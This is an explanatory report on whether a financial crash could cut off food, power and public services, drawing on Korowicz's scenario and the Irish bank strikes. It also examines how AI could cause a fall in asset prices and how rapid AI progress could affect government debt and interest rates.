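### The case that nothing would stop it

David Korowicz, a physicist who studies large-scale risks, has made the strongest case that a financial crash would go on to cut off food, power and public services. Resilience's *Trade Off* (2012) gives his own overview of the argument, and Friedemann's *Korowicz* reprints about half of the full study.

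In Korowicz's scenario, a eurozone government defaults and leaves the euro. Its banks shut for a week or more while officials convert accounts into a new currency. Depositors in other weak countries rush to withdraw their money. Within days, shops, pharmacies and petrol stations in the affected countries run low because they can't pay for new stock. After a week, almost all businesses there have closed. Factories elsewhere begin to stop for lack of parts, and their losses bring down more banks. The damage could become irreversible in as little as three weeks, as companies go bankrupt and idle equipment decays. Electricity would last longer than the banks, since a grid can run without minute-to-minute payments.

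Korowicz assumes that companies keep very little inventory, that one missing input can halt production, that trade depends on bank credit, that people have no substitute for banks, and that rescue attempts would fail. Some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

He is right about stocks. Under just-in-time production, companies order parts and goods to arrive shortly before they need them. *Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023) found that companies working this way sell more and have steadier sales on average, but are more sensitive to supply problems. An earlier version of the paper (Ortiz, 2021) estimated that just-in-time production makes the fall in output after an unexpected shock about 15% deeper. A 10% fall would become about 11.5%, which is still far from a standstill.

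The evidence for how fast supplies would fail is weaker, because it comes from physical stoppages. Korowicz draws on the logistics professor Alan McKinnon, who concluded in *Life without Trucks* (2011) that the British economy would collapse within a few days if all road haulage stopped. McKinnon also noted that blockades of oil refineries in September 2000 caused a national crisis in three or four days. But those blockades stopped the fuel from moving. After a bank failure, the fuel, lorries and drivers are all still there, so a supplier can deliver on credit or a government can order the delivery.

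The same distinction mattered in the fuel disruption of 2026. According to an analysis from Georgia Tech, European airlines cancelled flights because jet fuel had doubled in price, although Europe had about six weeks' supply. Asian petrochemical plants cut production because their raw materials had stopped arriving. With more money, the airlines could have resumed those flights, but the plants would still have needed a delivery to restart.

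Korowicz applies a rule from farming to missing inputs: the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth, however plentiful the others are. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 inputs and each has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time. The chance that they all do is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If the factory has two independent suppliers for every input, the chance rises to 99.9%. Korowicz accepts that substitutes keep factories running in normal times, but a banking failure could hit both suppliers at once, and the second would then add little protection.

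This is a serious worry for computer chips and some medicines, which may have only one or two makers. Food producers can improvise more easily. A bakery that runs out of wrappers can sell unwrapped bread, though it still needs flour, water and power. The 2011 tsunami in Japan, another of Korowicz's examples, left car plants on other continents short of parts, but the shortages eased within months and didn't spread through the rest of the economy.

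### Trade finance in 2008–09

Korowicz's evidence on trade credit comes mainly from the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In Friedemann's extract, he writes that letters of credit pay for over 90% of international shipping, and that banks' withdrawal from this business was blamed for a 93% fall in the Baltic Dry Index. That index tracks the cost of hiring ships to carry bulk goods such as grain and coal, which can fall much further than the amount of cargo. Amiti and Weinstein (2011), in *Did Trade Finance Contribute to the Global Trade Collapse?*, report that world exports fell by 17% between early 2008 and early 2009, while world output fell by 4.6%. The 90% figure also looks far too high, since a committee of central banks estimated in 2014 that letters of credit covered only about a sixth of world trade.

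Bems, Johnson and Yi (2013) reviewed the research in *The Great Trade Collapse* and concluded that exports fell mainly because people and companies spent less, above all on durable goods such as cars and machinery, which countries trade heavily. Companies running down their stocks and a shortage of credit for exporters probably made the fall larger.

Estimates of how much of the decline finance caused vary, but none is close to all of it. *Trade Finance and the Great Trade Collapse* (Ahn, Amiti and Weinstein, 2011) notes that economic models without financial problems can explain about 70–80% of the decline, which leaves 3 to 5 of the 17 percentage points for everything else, including finance. *Why Trade Finance Matters* (2020), by the IFC, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, says that multiple studies put the share due to trade finance at 15–20%, or about 3 percentage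 points.

The share can be larger when a country's own banks are in trouble. Amiti and Weinstein studied Japan's banking crises of the 1990s by matching exporters with the banks that financed their trade. They attributed about a third of the fall in exports to the banks' problems.

All these figures come from crises in which governments intervened. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised $250 billion of support for trade finance, and Korowicz says that official action in 2008 kept the freeze short. The figures therefore show that a rescued banking system did limited damage to trade, but we can't use them to estimate how much damage an unrescued one would do.

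### Ireland without its banks

The best evidence on whether people can manage without banks comes from Ireland. On 1 May 1970 a pay dispute closed the country's main banks, which had 640 branches and held about 60% of bank deposits. They reopened on 17 November and took until February to clear the backlog.

People kept writing cheques although no bank would process them. A cheque became an IOU that the recipient hoped to cash whenever the banks reopened. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) estimates that about ten million cheques, worth over £3,000 million, changed hands this way. Pubs and shops swapped their surplus cash for cheques from employers, who used the cash to pay wages. One publican near Dublin held thousands of pounds in cheques but accepted them only from regulars.

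Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, draws on surveys that the Irish central bank carried out soon after the bank closure. Fewer than 10% of the manufacturers surveyed had to cut imports because of payment problems, and the industry confederation heard of no company that had to stop production during the closure. The government paid wages and pensions in cash from the central bank.

The closure still did harm. The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970* reprints a report that cash for wages was already growing scarce in the third week. About 60% of companies had to move staff onto handling payments. One builder with ten employees told a reporter that he would have been hiring thirty without the strike. The British government couldn't pay interest to some Irish holders of its bonds because the list of owners was locked in a bank vault.

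In the classic study of the closures, the economist Antoin Murphy (1978) described how a large network of private credit had replaced bank money. Later researchers disagree about what he found. Norman and Zimmerman report that Murphy saw no harm to retail sales in 1970, whereas Krueger reports significant falls in two of seven months. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, say that sales during the strikes were significantly below what Murphy would otherwise have expected.

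Horgan and colleagues studied an earlier strike, which closed more than 99% of Ireland's commercial bank branches for three months in 1966. The economy grew by 0.8% that year, below the official forecast of 3.8% and an academic forecast of 3.5%. Electricity production fell by 8.6% in the first month, and many livestock markets stopped because farmers couldn't get cash or credit. Industries with larger stocks kept up production better, which fits Korowicz's view of why stocks matter. Other strikes that year may explain part of the shortfall in growth. Even if the bank closures caused all of it, they reduced growth by about three percentage points, and Ireland had nothing like the food crisis Korowicz describes.

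Ireland might not have coped for much longer in 1970. Krueger points out that uncleared cheques kept piling up, and gives a condition for a person or company to be able to pay when the banks reopen:

(1 − f) × R + D + C + O ≥ W

R is the value of the cheques a business has received, f is the share of them that bounce, D is what it had in the bank at the start, C is its cash, O is the overdraft it can expect, and W is the value of the cheques it has written. Suppose a shop receives and writes £100 of cheques a week and has £60 in deposits, cash and overdraft combined. If 2% of the cheques it receives bounce, it can cover its own for 30 weeks, slightly longer than the banks were shut. If 5% bounce, it can cover them for 12 weeks. After that its own cheques bounce, which raises f for everyone it has paid. About 60% of the retailers surveyed either were unsure how much longer they would have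 accepted cheques or would have accepted them only for a limited time.

### Would it work with electronic payments?

Ireland had several advantages in 1970. People had warning of the strike and withdrew cash beforehand. Some smaller banks stayed open, and their deposits rose by 70%. British pounds were worth the same as Irish ones, and the amount of British money circulating in Ireland rose from about £5 million to £40 million. Traders often knew their customers. Above all, nobody doubted that the banks were solvent, so a cheque from an honest person with money in the bank would probably clear once the banks reopened.

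Little of this would help in a country where most people pay by card or phone. A card payment is an instruction to a bank's computers, so it fails if those computers are off. Few people now carry a chequebook or keep a month's cash at home, and a supermarket cashier doesn't know which customers are creditworthy. Shops could still sell to regular customers on credit, and large employers could arrange credit with food chains, but they would have to set this up in the middle of a crisis.

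However, a bankrupt modern bank can still process payments. Iceland's banks were insolvent in 2008 but kept their payment systems running. Ireland's banks shut in 1970 even though they were solvent. Greece's payments were only partly cut off in 2015, when it closed its banks for three weeks to stop a run. Depositors could take out only €60 a day and importers struggled to pay foreign suppliers, but domestic card payments still worked and supermarkets stayed stocked. This was much milder than Korowicz predicted for a closure of this length, though Greece kept the euro and its banks kept their emergency loans from the central bank.

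Nobody has seen a rich country's banks become insolvent and its electronic payments stop at the same time. The nearest recent cases are computer failures at single banking groups. Horgan and colleagues mention one in 2012 that affected customers of Royal Bank of Scotland, NatWest and Ulster Bank for several weeks. Customers of other banks could still pay as usual.

### What an economic model counts as collapse

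Economic models are of limited help with these later stages because most leave out shops, police and power stations. In *From debt crises to financial crashes (and back)*, Grasselli and Nguyen Huu (2026) simulate an economy in which companies borrow both to invest and to speculate. The more they borrow to speculate, the more likely share prices are to drop suddenly. When the market does badly, banks charge companies more for loans. If rates stay high for long, debts grow faster than companies can repay them, and investment and jobs disappear.

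Grasselli and Nguyen Huu count a simulation as a collapse if, at any point in 150 years, employment falls to 5% of the workforce or less, or companies' debts minus their deposits reach ten years' output. They also count simulations that fail to produce a numerical result. They ran the model 5,000 times for each setting and found that collapse is more common when banks raise rates sharply after a market fall and less common when the market's trend recovers quickly.

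This definition doesn't include public order. The model has no government and no stocks of goods, and its banks never run out of money to lend. Public order would probably break down long before unemployment reached 95%, but a city could also lose its water supply while nearly everyone had a job. AI makes employment an even less reliable measure, because if machines did almost all the work, employment could fall below 5% while output was higher than ever.

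### Where intervention has worked

Guarantees and central-bank loans have a long record of stopping runs on solvent banks. Korowicz argued in 2012 that these tools were worn out, because interest rates were already low and the governments that would have to rescue the banks were too deeply in debt. About five weeks after his overview appeared, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell, and the central bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme it then announced. The lasting fall in oil production that Korowicz also warned of didn't happen either. In 2018 the United States produced more oil than in 1970, its supposed peak.

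Governments have also intervened later in the chain. In January 2001, California had rolling blackouts partly because generators were reluctant to sell power to its two largest electricity companies, which were running out of money. The state began buying power itself within days. One of the companies, PG&E, went bankrupt that April but kept supplying its customers. More blackouts followed that spring, but each lasted only hours.

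Later in 2001 the province of Buenos Aires ran out of pesos and paid its staff partly in small bonds called patacones. Shops accepted them, largely because people could use them to pay taxes, so workers could still buy food even though the province was close to bankruptcy. The national government later exchanged the bonds for pesos.

In wartime, governments have kept food moving by rationing it and telling suppliers where to deliver. No rich country has tried this during a failure of electronic payments, when officials might be unable to pay suppliers or check who had received what. No one has had to restart supply chains after weeks of bank closures in many large economies at once, either.

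All of these measures depend on people trusting whoever backs them. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts, more than twice the country's yearly output. Depositors kept their money, but the banks' losses were so large that by late 2010 the state had to take rescue loans from the IMF and other European governments. If a crash hit all the large economies at once, there might be no government left able to lend on that scale.

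## How could AI cause a sharp fall in asset prices?

AI could cause a sharp fall in asset prices if AI companies earn less than investors expect. Their shares would fall and some of the loans behind their data centres would go bad, mainly hurting people who invested in AI. Prices could also fall sharply if AI works as well as its developers hope but takes away the incomes that people and other companies need to repay their debts. That would hurt people who invested in almost anything else. Neither kind of crash would cut off food, power or policing by itself.

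### Why a small disappointment can cause a large fall

Under the textbook formula, price = D / (r − g), a share with a dividend (D) of $4, a required return (r) of 7% and expected growth (g) of 4% is worth $4 / 0.03, or $133. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3%, the share's value falls by a quarter, to $4 / 0.04, or $100, even though the company is still growing.

The loss is larger when investors start out optimistic. If they had expected growth of only 1%, the share would have been worth $67, and a one-percentage-point fall in expected growth would have cut its price by 14% instead of 25%. This is why the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies.

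AI companies could earn less than investors expect even if the technology succeeds. If several companies offer equally good models, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running them, and customers would get most of the benefit. Something similar happened with the internet. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover, although internet use kept growing throughout.

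In the second route, investors come to expect shrinking dividends from companies that AI replaces, which can wipe out most of the value of those companies' shares. Rapid AI progress could also raise the discount rate, r, because people who expect to be richer save less. A higher r lowers the price of every share.

### How companies pay for the data centres

Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Until this year, their strong cash flows limited how much they had to borrow, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the November 2026 financial stability report by the Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank. But *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion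 in all of 2023. Such debt now makes up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6%.

Much data-centre construction is funded by debt that never appears on the hyperscalers' books. Suppose a developer wants to build a $10 billion data centre. A hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease, and the developer borrows $9 billion against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease until the building goes into use. If demand for AI falls short, the hyperscaler still owes the rent and the developer still owes its lenders.

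Meta, for example, kept the debt for its $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana off its balance sheet by using a joint venture that was 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. It has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it thinks payment is unlikely. Other commitments are take-or-pay contracts, which require a company to pay for chips or electricity whether or not it needs them.

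The developers borrow from banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskiest debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies. When prices fall, investors may not know who has taken the losses. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this uncertainty "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts".

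Chipmakers also fund some of the demand for AI chips themselves. In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which then spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for any AI. Investors who extrapolate from those sales will overestimate future growth. Such deals can also make a fall in prices worse, because a struggling laboratory buys fewer chips just as the chipmaker's stake in it loses value.

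### The $4 trillion of commitments

Three central banks have tried to add up these promises. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the ECB's total, and *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the Bank of England's.

| | Companies | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECB** | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | Commitments off the balance sheet | Over $4 trillion |
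| **Fed** | The same companies without Anthropic | Leases that haven't started, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| **Bank of England** | Hyperscalers | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, plus debt already issued | Slightly over $4 trillion |

Treating these totals as $4 trillion of hidden loans would overstate the companies' debt. In the newsletter *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026), the small advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's figure from the seven companies' filings. It found $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and only $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. The purchase contracts include ordinary orders for things the companies expect to use. The totals also count payments due over decades at face value. At an interest rate of 6%, a promise to pay $100 in 20 years is worth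 about $31 today.

Still, these commitments limit how fast the companies can cut back. A hyperscaler with too many data centres can cancel plans for new ones, but it has to keep paying for those it has already leased. Nvidia also nearly doubled the total of guarantees in August 2026, when it agreed to cover up to $105 billion if a tenant at a planned Ohio campus, where OpenAI is to pay rent, becomes insolvent or stops paying. Nvidia would have to pay most when AI companies were failing and its own chip sales were falling.

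### How much it resembles 2008

The ECB paper *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026) identifies five similarities between AI financing and the 2008 financial crisis. Companies have obligations that work like debt but aren't reported as debt, and some revenue comes from sales that the seller financed itself. Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings, some loans last longer than the equipment they pay for, and borrowing is growing outside the banks.

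In December 2007 the American bank Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles that it had kept off its books, to prevent downgrades and forced sales. Hyperscalers have also kept debt for the AI build-out off their books. If AI earnings disappoint, the European Central Bank expects them to bring this debt onto their books gradually, which would weaken their credit ratings. They would still have more time than Citigroup had.

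In 2008, banks were short of capital and depended on lenders who could withdraw overnight. By contrast, the ECB now describes eurozone banks as well capitalised, with little direct exposure to AI assets, though they lend to funds that have more. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that when the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit markets worldwide, the direct losses to eurozone institutions were limited, but insurers and pension funds could lose more as other bonds and shares fell.

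That makes the dotcom crash the better guide to the first route, unless losses at insurers and funds are much larger than regulators can see. Shareholders lost trillions of dollars then, but the American recession of 2001 was mild. A repeat would cost more because more people own shares. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a fall on that scale would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion.

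Official estimates of the wider damage are more modest. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter lending, would reduce world growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The same month, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put private credit loans to AI companies at more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. Borrowing has grown a lot since then, so both figures may now understate the risk.

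People in finance have become more worried about AI. In the Fed's autumn survey, 87% of contacts named it as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. But the Fed asked only 23 people, and Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) notes that their concerns included cyberattacks, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how many expected AI shares to crash.

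### The share-price fall of November 2026

Within days of the Fed's report, ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a market that had "tumbled again" on worries that the AI boom might be over. Nvidia was also in turmoil because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November.

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell sharply in November but had partly recovered by the end of the month. It ended October at about 7,540. On 11 November it stood at about 7,620, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Up 1.3% as Tech Pulls the Market Higher* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports a close of 7,345 on 30 November, which left the index down 2.6% for the month.

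The size of the fall in between depends on which report of the recovery is right. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Up 4.8%, Led by a 6.5% Surge* (2026) reports that the index rose 4.8% on 23 November, the day Huang returned and Nvidia's shares rose 31%. That implies a close of about 6,910 the previous Friday, 9% below the 11 November level. But EconoTimes' *Wall Street Ends Thanksgiving Week Higher* (2026) gives a gain of only 1.6% for the whole week, which implies a Friday close of about 7,180 and a fall of 6%.

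Either way, the fall was far smaller than the 25% loss that Barro and Ursúa count as a crash. From its level on 11 November, the S&P 500 would have had to drop to about 5,700 to meet that definition, and to about 2,500 to lose the two-thirds that this report requires for an economic collapse. The recovery doesn't show that AI shares are safe, since the Nasdaq had several strong rallies on its way down between 2000 and 2002.

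### When success causes the crash

The best-known account of the second route is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, also called the "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published in February 2026. It is written as an imaginary memo from June 2028, and the firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, shares fall because AI exceeds expectations.

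The fall could start with software companies. Customers realise they could use AI to build their own versions of the programs they rent, so they demand discounts. Many also lay off staff and cancel the software licences those staff used. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

Other industries then do the same. In Citrini's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14%. A weaker economy doesn't slow the spending on AI, because companies that sell less have even more reason to cut costs.

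Next, consumers spend less. Citrini says white-collar workers hold half of American jobs but account for about three-quarters of discretionary (non-essential) spending. A 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts that spending by 3–4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and such newcomers push down the pay of existing drivers. People who still have jobs start saving in case they lose theirs too.

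The losses then reach lenders. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that subscribers would keep renewing. In the scenario, the customer-service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan in 2027, and its lenders value the loan at 58 cents on the dollar. Some of these loans belong to life insurers, which bought them with the savings of ordinary households. Regulators demand that the insurers hold more capital against the loans, so they have to raise money or sell assets while prices are falling, and markets crash in November 2027.

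Mortgages are the last and largest worry. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers' incomes would stay roughly the same. Suppose the product manager pays $3,000 a month on a mortgage. Those payments take up 20% of a $180,000 salary but 80% of a $45,000 one. In the scenario, by June 2028 house prices have fallen by 11% in a year in San Francisco, and more borrowers are missing payments in areas with many technology and finance workers.

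At that point unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak of nearly 8,000. Citrini thinks the fall could reach 57% if the mortgage market breaks. The memo says that "repricing is not the same as collapse", and neither fall is large enough to count as an economic collapse as this report defines it. Citrini describes a recession but doesn't say how far output drops.

### How markets and economists responded

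The S&P 500 fell by about 1% on the first trading day after Citrini published the scenario. Shares in American Express and the delivery company DoorDash, both of which the scenario had described as victims, fell by more than 5%. New uncertainty about American tariffs also hurt the market that day, so the scenario can't explain the whole fall.

Economists questioned whether the lost pay would reduce spending by so much. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that higher productivity normally raises total income, and the economics writer Noah Smith complained that the scenario had no explicit model of the economy. Suppose a company replaces staff who earned $100 million a year, and spent $90 million of it, with AI that costs $40 million a year. The company's owners gain $60 million and might spend $20 million of it, while the AI supplier spends its $40 million on chips, electricity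 and construction. Spending falls from $90 million to $60 million, a serious loss but much less than the full $90 million. The owners' savings could also fund investment elsewhere, if companies see anything worth investing in.

Citrini also says little about what consumers gain from lower prices. In its scenario, AI cuts the commission for a home buyer's agent from as much as 3% of the price to under 1%. On a $400,000 house, a cut from 3% would leave the buyer and seller more than $8,000 to spend on other things. But cheaper services would do little to help the former product manager, whose mortgage payment would stay the same.

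Another objection is that the cost of computing power could slow layoffs. Citadel Securities argued that if companies rushed to replace workers with AI, demand for computing power would raise its cost until some workers were cheaper than AI. This effect would be weaker if the cost of running AI keeps falling.

The government in Citrini's scenario also responds unusually slowly. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, and by then Congress had approved about $2 trillion of relief. In the scenario, Congress is still arguing when unemployment passes 10%. Citrini defends this by arguing that everyone expected the pandemic to end, whereas displaced workers might need support permanently, at a time when federal tax revenue is 12% below forecast. The Fed could lower interest rates and buy bad loans, but neither would make employers need workers again.

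These replies make a crash as fast and deep as Citrini's look unlikely, but they do less to rule out the losses on loans. The economy can grow while a software company defaults or a borrower loses a house. If a few insurers hold many such loans, they could fail even when total income is rising.

### Which assets each route would hurt

The two routes have opposite effects on several assets, so a fall in share prices doesn't by itself show which is happening.

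| | AI earns less than expected | AI succeeds and replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares in AI companies and chipmakers** | Fall most | Hold up at first, but could fall in a general crash |
| **Shares in software and payment companies** | Fall with the market, but some could recover as the threat from AI fades | Fall early and may never recover |
| **Bonds and loans for data centres** | Some default | Mostly get repaid |
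| **Loans to software companies** | Little direct effect | Many default |
| **Houses and mortgages** | Modest losses, mainly where AI companies employ many people | Large losses where white-collar jobs disappear |
| **Government bonds** | Probably rise as investors look for safety | Could rise or fall |

Government bond prices are the hardest to predict. In Citrini's scenario, investors expect a weaker economy, and the yield (yearly return) on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%. That fall would raise the price of such a bond by about 9%. Faster growth or lower tax revenue could instead lower bond prices. Borrowing by AI companies seems to have had little effect so far, at least in Europe. The ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), wrote to members of the European Parliament that large bond sales by hyperscalers had raised those companies' borrowing costs but had no significant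 impact on government bond yields. She expected AI companies to borrow much more in the coming years.

Neither route damages farms, waterworks or power stations. As in any other crash, essential services would be at risk only if the losses stopped payments or left a government unable to pay its staff, or if a cyberattack or other event outside finance damaged the services directly.

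## What would rapid AI progress do to government debt?

Rapid AI progress could make government debt easier to repay if economic growth and tax revenue rise faster than interest rates and benefit payments, but harder if interest rates rise before growth does, or if the gains go to people and companies that the government barely taxes.

### The debt equation

Economists measure government debt as a share of GDP, the yearly output from which a government collects its taxes. Each year this share changes by roughly:

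change in debt = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt + primary deficit

Suppose a government's debt is 120% of GDP. If the average interest rate it pays equals the economy's growth rate, debt as a share of GDP rises only by the primary deficit, which is spending excluding interest, minus revenue. If the interest rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate, the debt share rises by an extra 3.6% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces.

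With a primary deficit of 2% of GDP, two decades could go like this:

| | Debt at the start | Debt ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Interest rate equals growth** | 120% | 140% |
| **Interest rate 3 points above growth** | 120% | 184% |
| **Then growth 3 points above the interest rate** | 184% | 153% |

Ten good years don't undo ten bad ones in this example, because the government keeps running a primary deficit in both. A government also has to get through the bad years before it can benefit from the good ones.

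Higher market rates raise a government's interest bill gradually, because most government bonds pay a fixed rate until they mature. The government pays the higher rates only on new borrowing and on debt it refinances. About a third of the US government's tradable debt matures within a year. If market rates rose by 3 percentage points and a government with debt of 120% of GDP refinanced a third of it, its yearly interest bill would rise by 1.2% of GDP at first. The increase would reach 3.6% of GDP only after the rest had matured and been refinanced.

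Faster growth, by contrast, immediately reduces the whole debt as a share of GDP. If growth and market rates both jumped by 3 percentage points at the same time, the government would gain for several years at the expense of investors who had locked in the old rates. When market rates rise by 3 points, a ten-year bond that pays 4.2% loses about a fifth of its price, and a thirty-year bond that pays 4.8% loses about a third.

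### Why AI could raise interest rates

The best-known argument that AI would raise interest rates comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Someone who lends $100 for a year gives up the chance to spend it now. They will want more than $100 back if they are impatient, if they might not be alive next year, or if they expect to be richer by then, when an extra dollar would matter less to them. In a simple model without uncertainty, the interest rate has to make up for all of these:

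real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, 3% growth makes an extra dollar about 3% less valuable, and if it is 2, about 6% less valuable.

If people discount the future by 1% a year, their aversion to uneven consumption over time is 1, and the economy grows 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points even without growth, because people who doubt they will survive see less reason to save.

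Subtracting growth from both sides gives the gap that matters for government debt:

interest rate − growth = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion − 1) × growth

So faster growth helps the government only if aversion is below 1. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 5%. With aversion of 2, the interest rate rises by 6 points and the gap widens by 3, as in the bad decade above. With aversion of 0.5, the rate rises by 1.5 points and the gap narrows by 1.5. Economists usually assume a value between 0.5 and 5, which is too wide a range to settle whether growth would help.

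Long-term rates could also rise years before growth does. Suppose investors expect growth of 2% for five years and then 10%. With impatience of 1% and aversion of 1, the one-year real rate stays at 3% for now, but a ten-year bond pays about 7% because it covers both periods. A government that issues such bonds pays the higher rate from the start, while its tax revenue grows no faster than before. It could borrow for one year at a time, but it would have to refinance all its debt every year, including in a crisis.

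*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), warns that this delay would be especially hard on governments with large debts. If investors were wrong about AI, governments might borrow at high rates and never get the expected growth.

### How well does the formula fit the evidence?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasts for 89 countries. They estimated real rates in two ways, from bonds whose payments rise with inflation and from the yields on ordinary bonds minus expected inflation. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, averaging 0.53. If that held for AI, rates would rise by less than growth, and debt would become easier to sustain.

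But ordinary changes in growth are a weak guide to the effects of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues left out cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, whereas their AI scenario involves growth above 30%. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real interest rates. A risk of extinction would raise rates without producing any growth to cover the higher interest payments.

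Growth might also not raise rates, for two reasons. The first is uncertainty, which lowers rates because people who fear a bad outcome save more. With aversion of 2, if growth typically lands 10 percentage points above or below its average, this effect lowers the real rate by about 2 points. The second is that the kind of growth matters, and Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that there is more than one kind. If AI mainly gives people new products to want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become, and they would have no reason to save less.

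Long-term yields don't suggest that investors expect explosive growth. At the end of 2025, ten-year US government bonds yielded about 4.2% and thirty-year bonds about 4.8%. Inflation-protected ten-year bonds yielded about 1.9%, far below the 31% in the example. In the January 2023 forum post that first made this argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, which makes it more plausible that markets were wrong. A third possibility is that the formula leaves out something important.

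### What bond yields do when new models come out

Investors' reactions to AI news seem to contradict the formula. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release.

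Yields fell mainly around releases that made AI progress look faster. Andrews and Farboodi measured this with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 of the releases, and yields fell clearly. They moved it later around the other 13, and yields did not change significantly.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and plenty of other news moved bonds in those years. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. To check for coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Few of the random sets showed falls as large as the real ones within three weeks on either side of the dates. When the window was widened to six weeks, the result for all 30 releases was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing many bonds, but the result for the 17 "faster"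 releases was still significant. The direction of the pattern stayed the same when they left out any one, two or three dates.

The falls are harder to interpret. In a simple model, they imply that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. Across 30 releases, the reductions total about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

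Inequality is one reason interest rates might stay low despite fast growth. The people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the people who own AI shares. If AI makes shareholders rich but threatens everyone else's wages, worried workers may save more and accept lower rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. On the debt equation alone, a government debt of 120% of GDP would shrink by about 13 points in the first year, before any primary deficit. But AI also automates most human labour in the model, so the government would lose much of its usual tax revenue.

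The economist Ricardo Caballero has suggested a related explanation, in which AI raises the wealth of rich households, who save a large share of it and push rates down. Others think rates fall because AI makes the US government more likely to repay its debts. If that were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of such falls.

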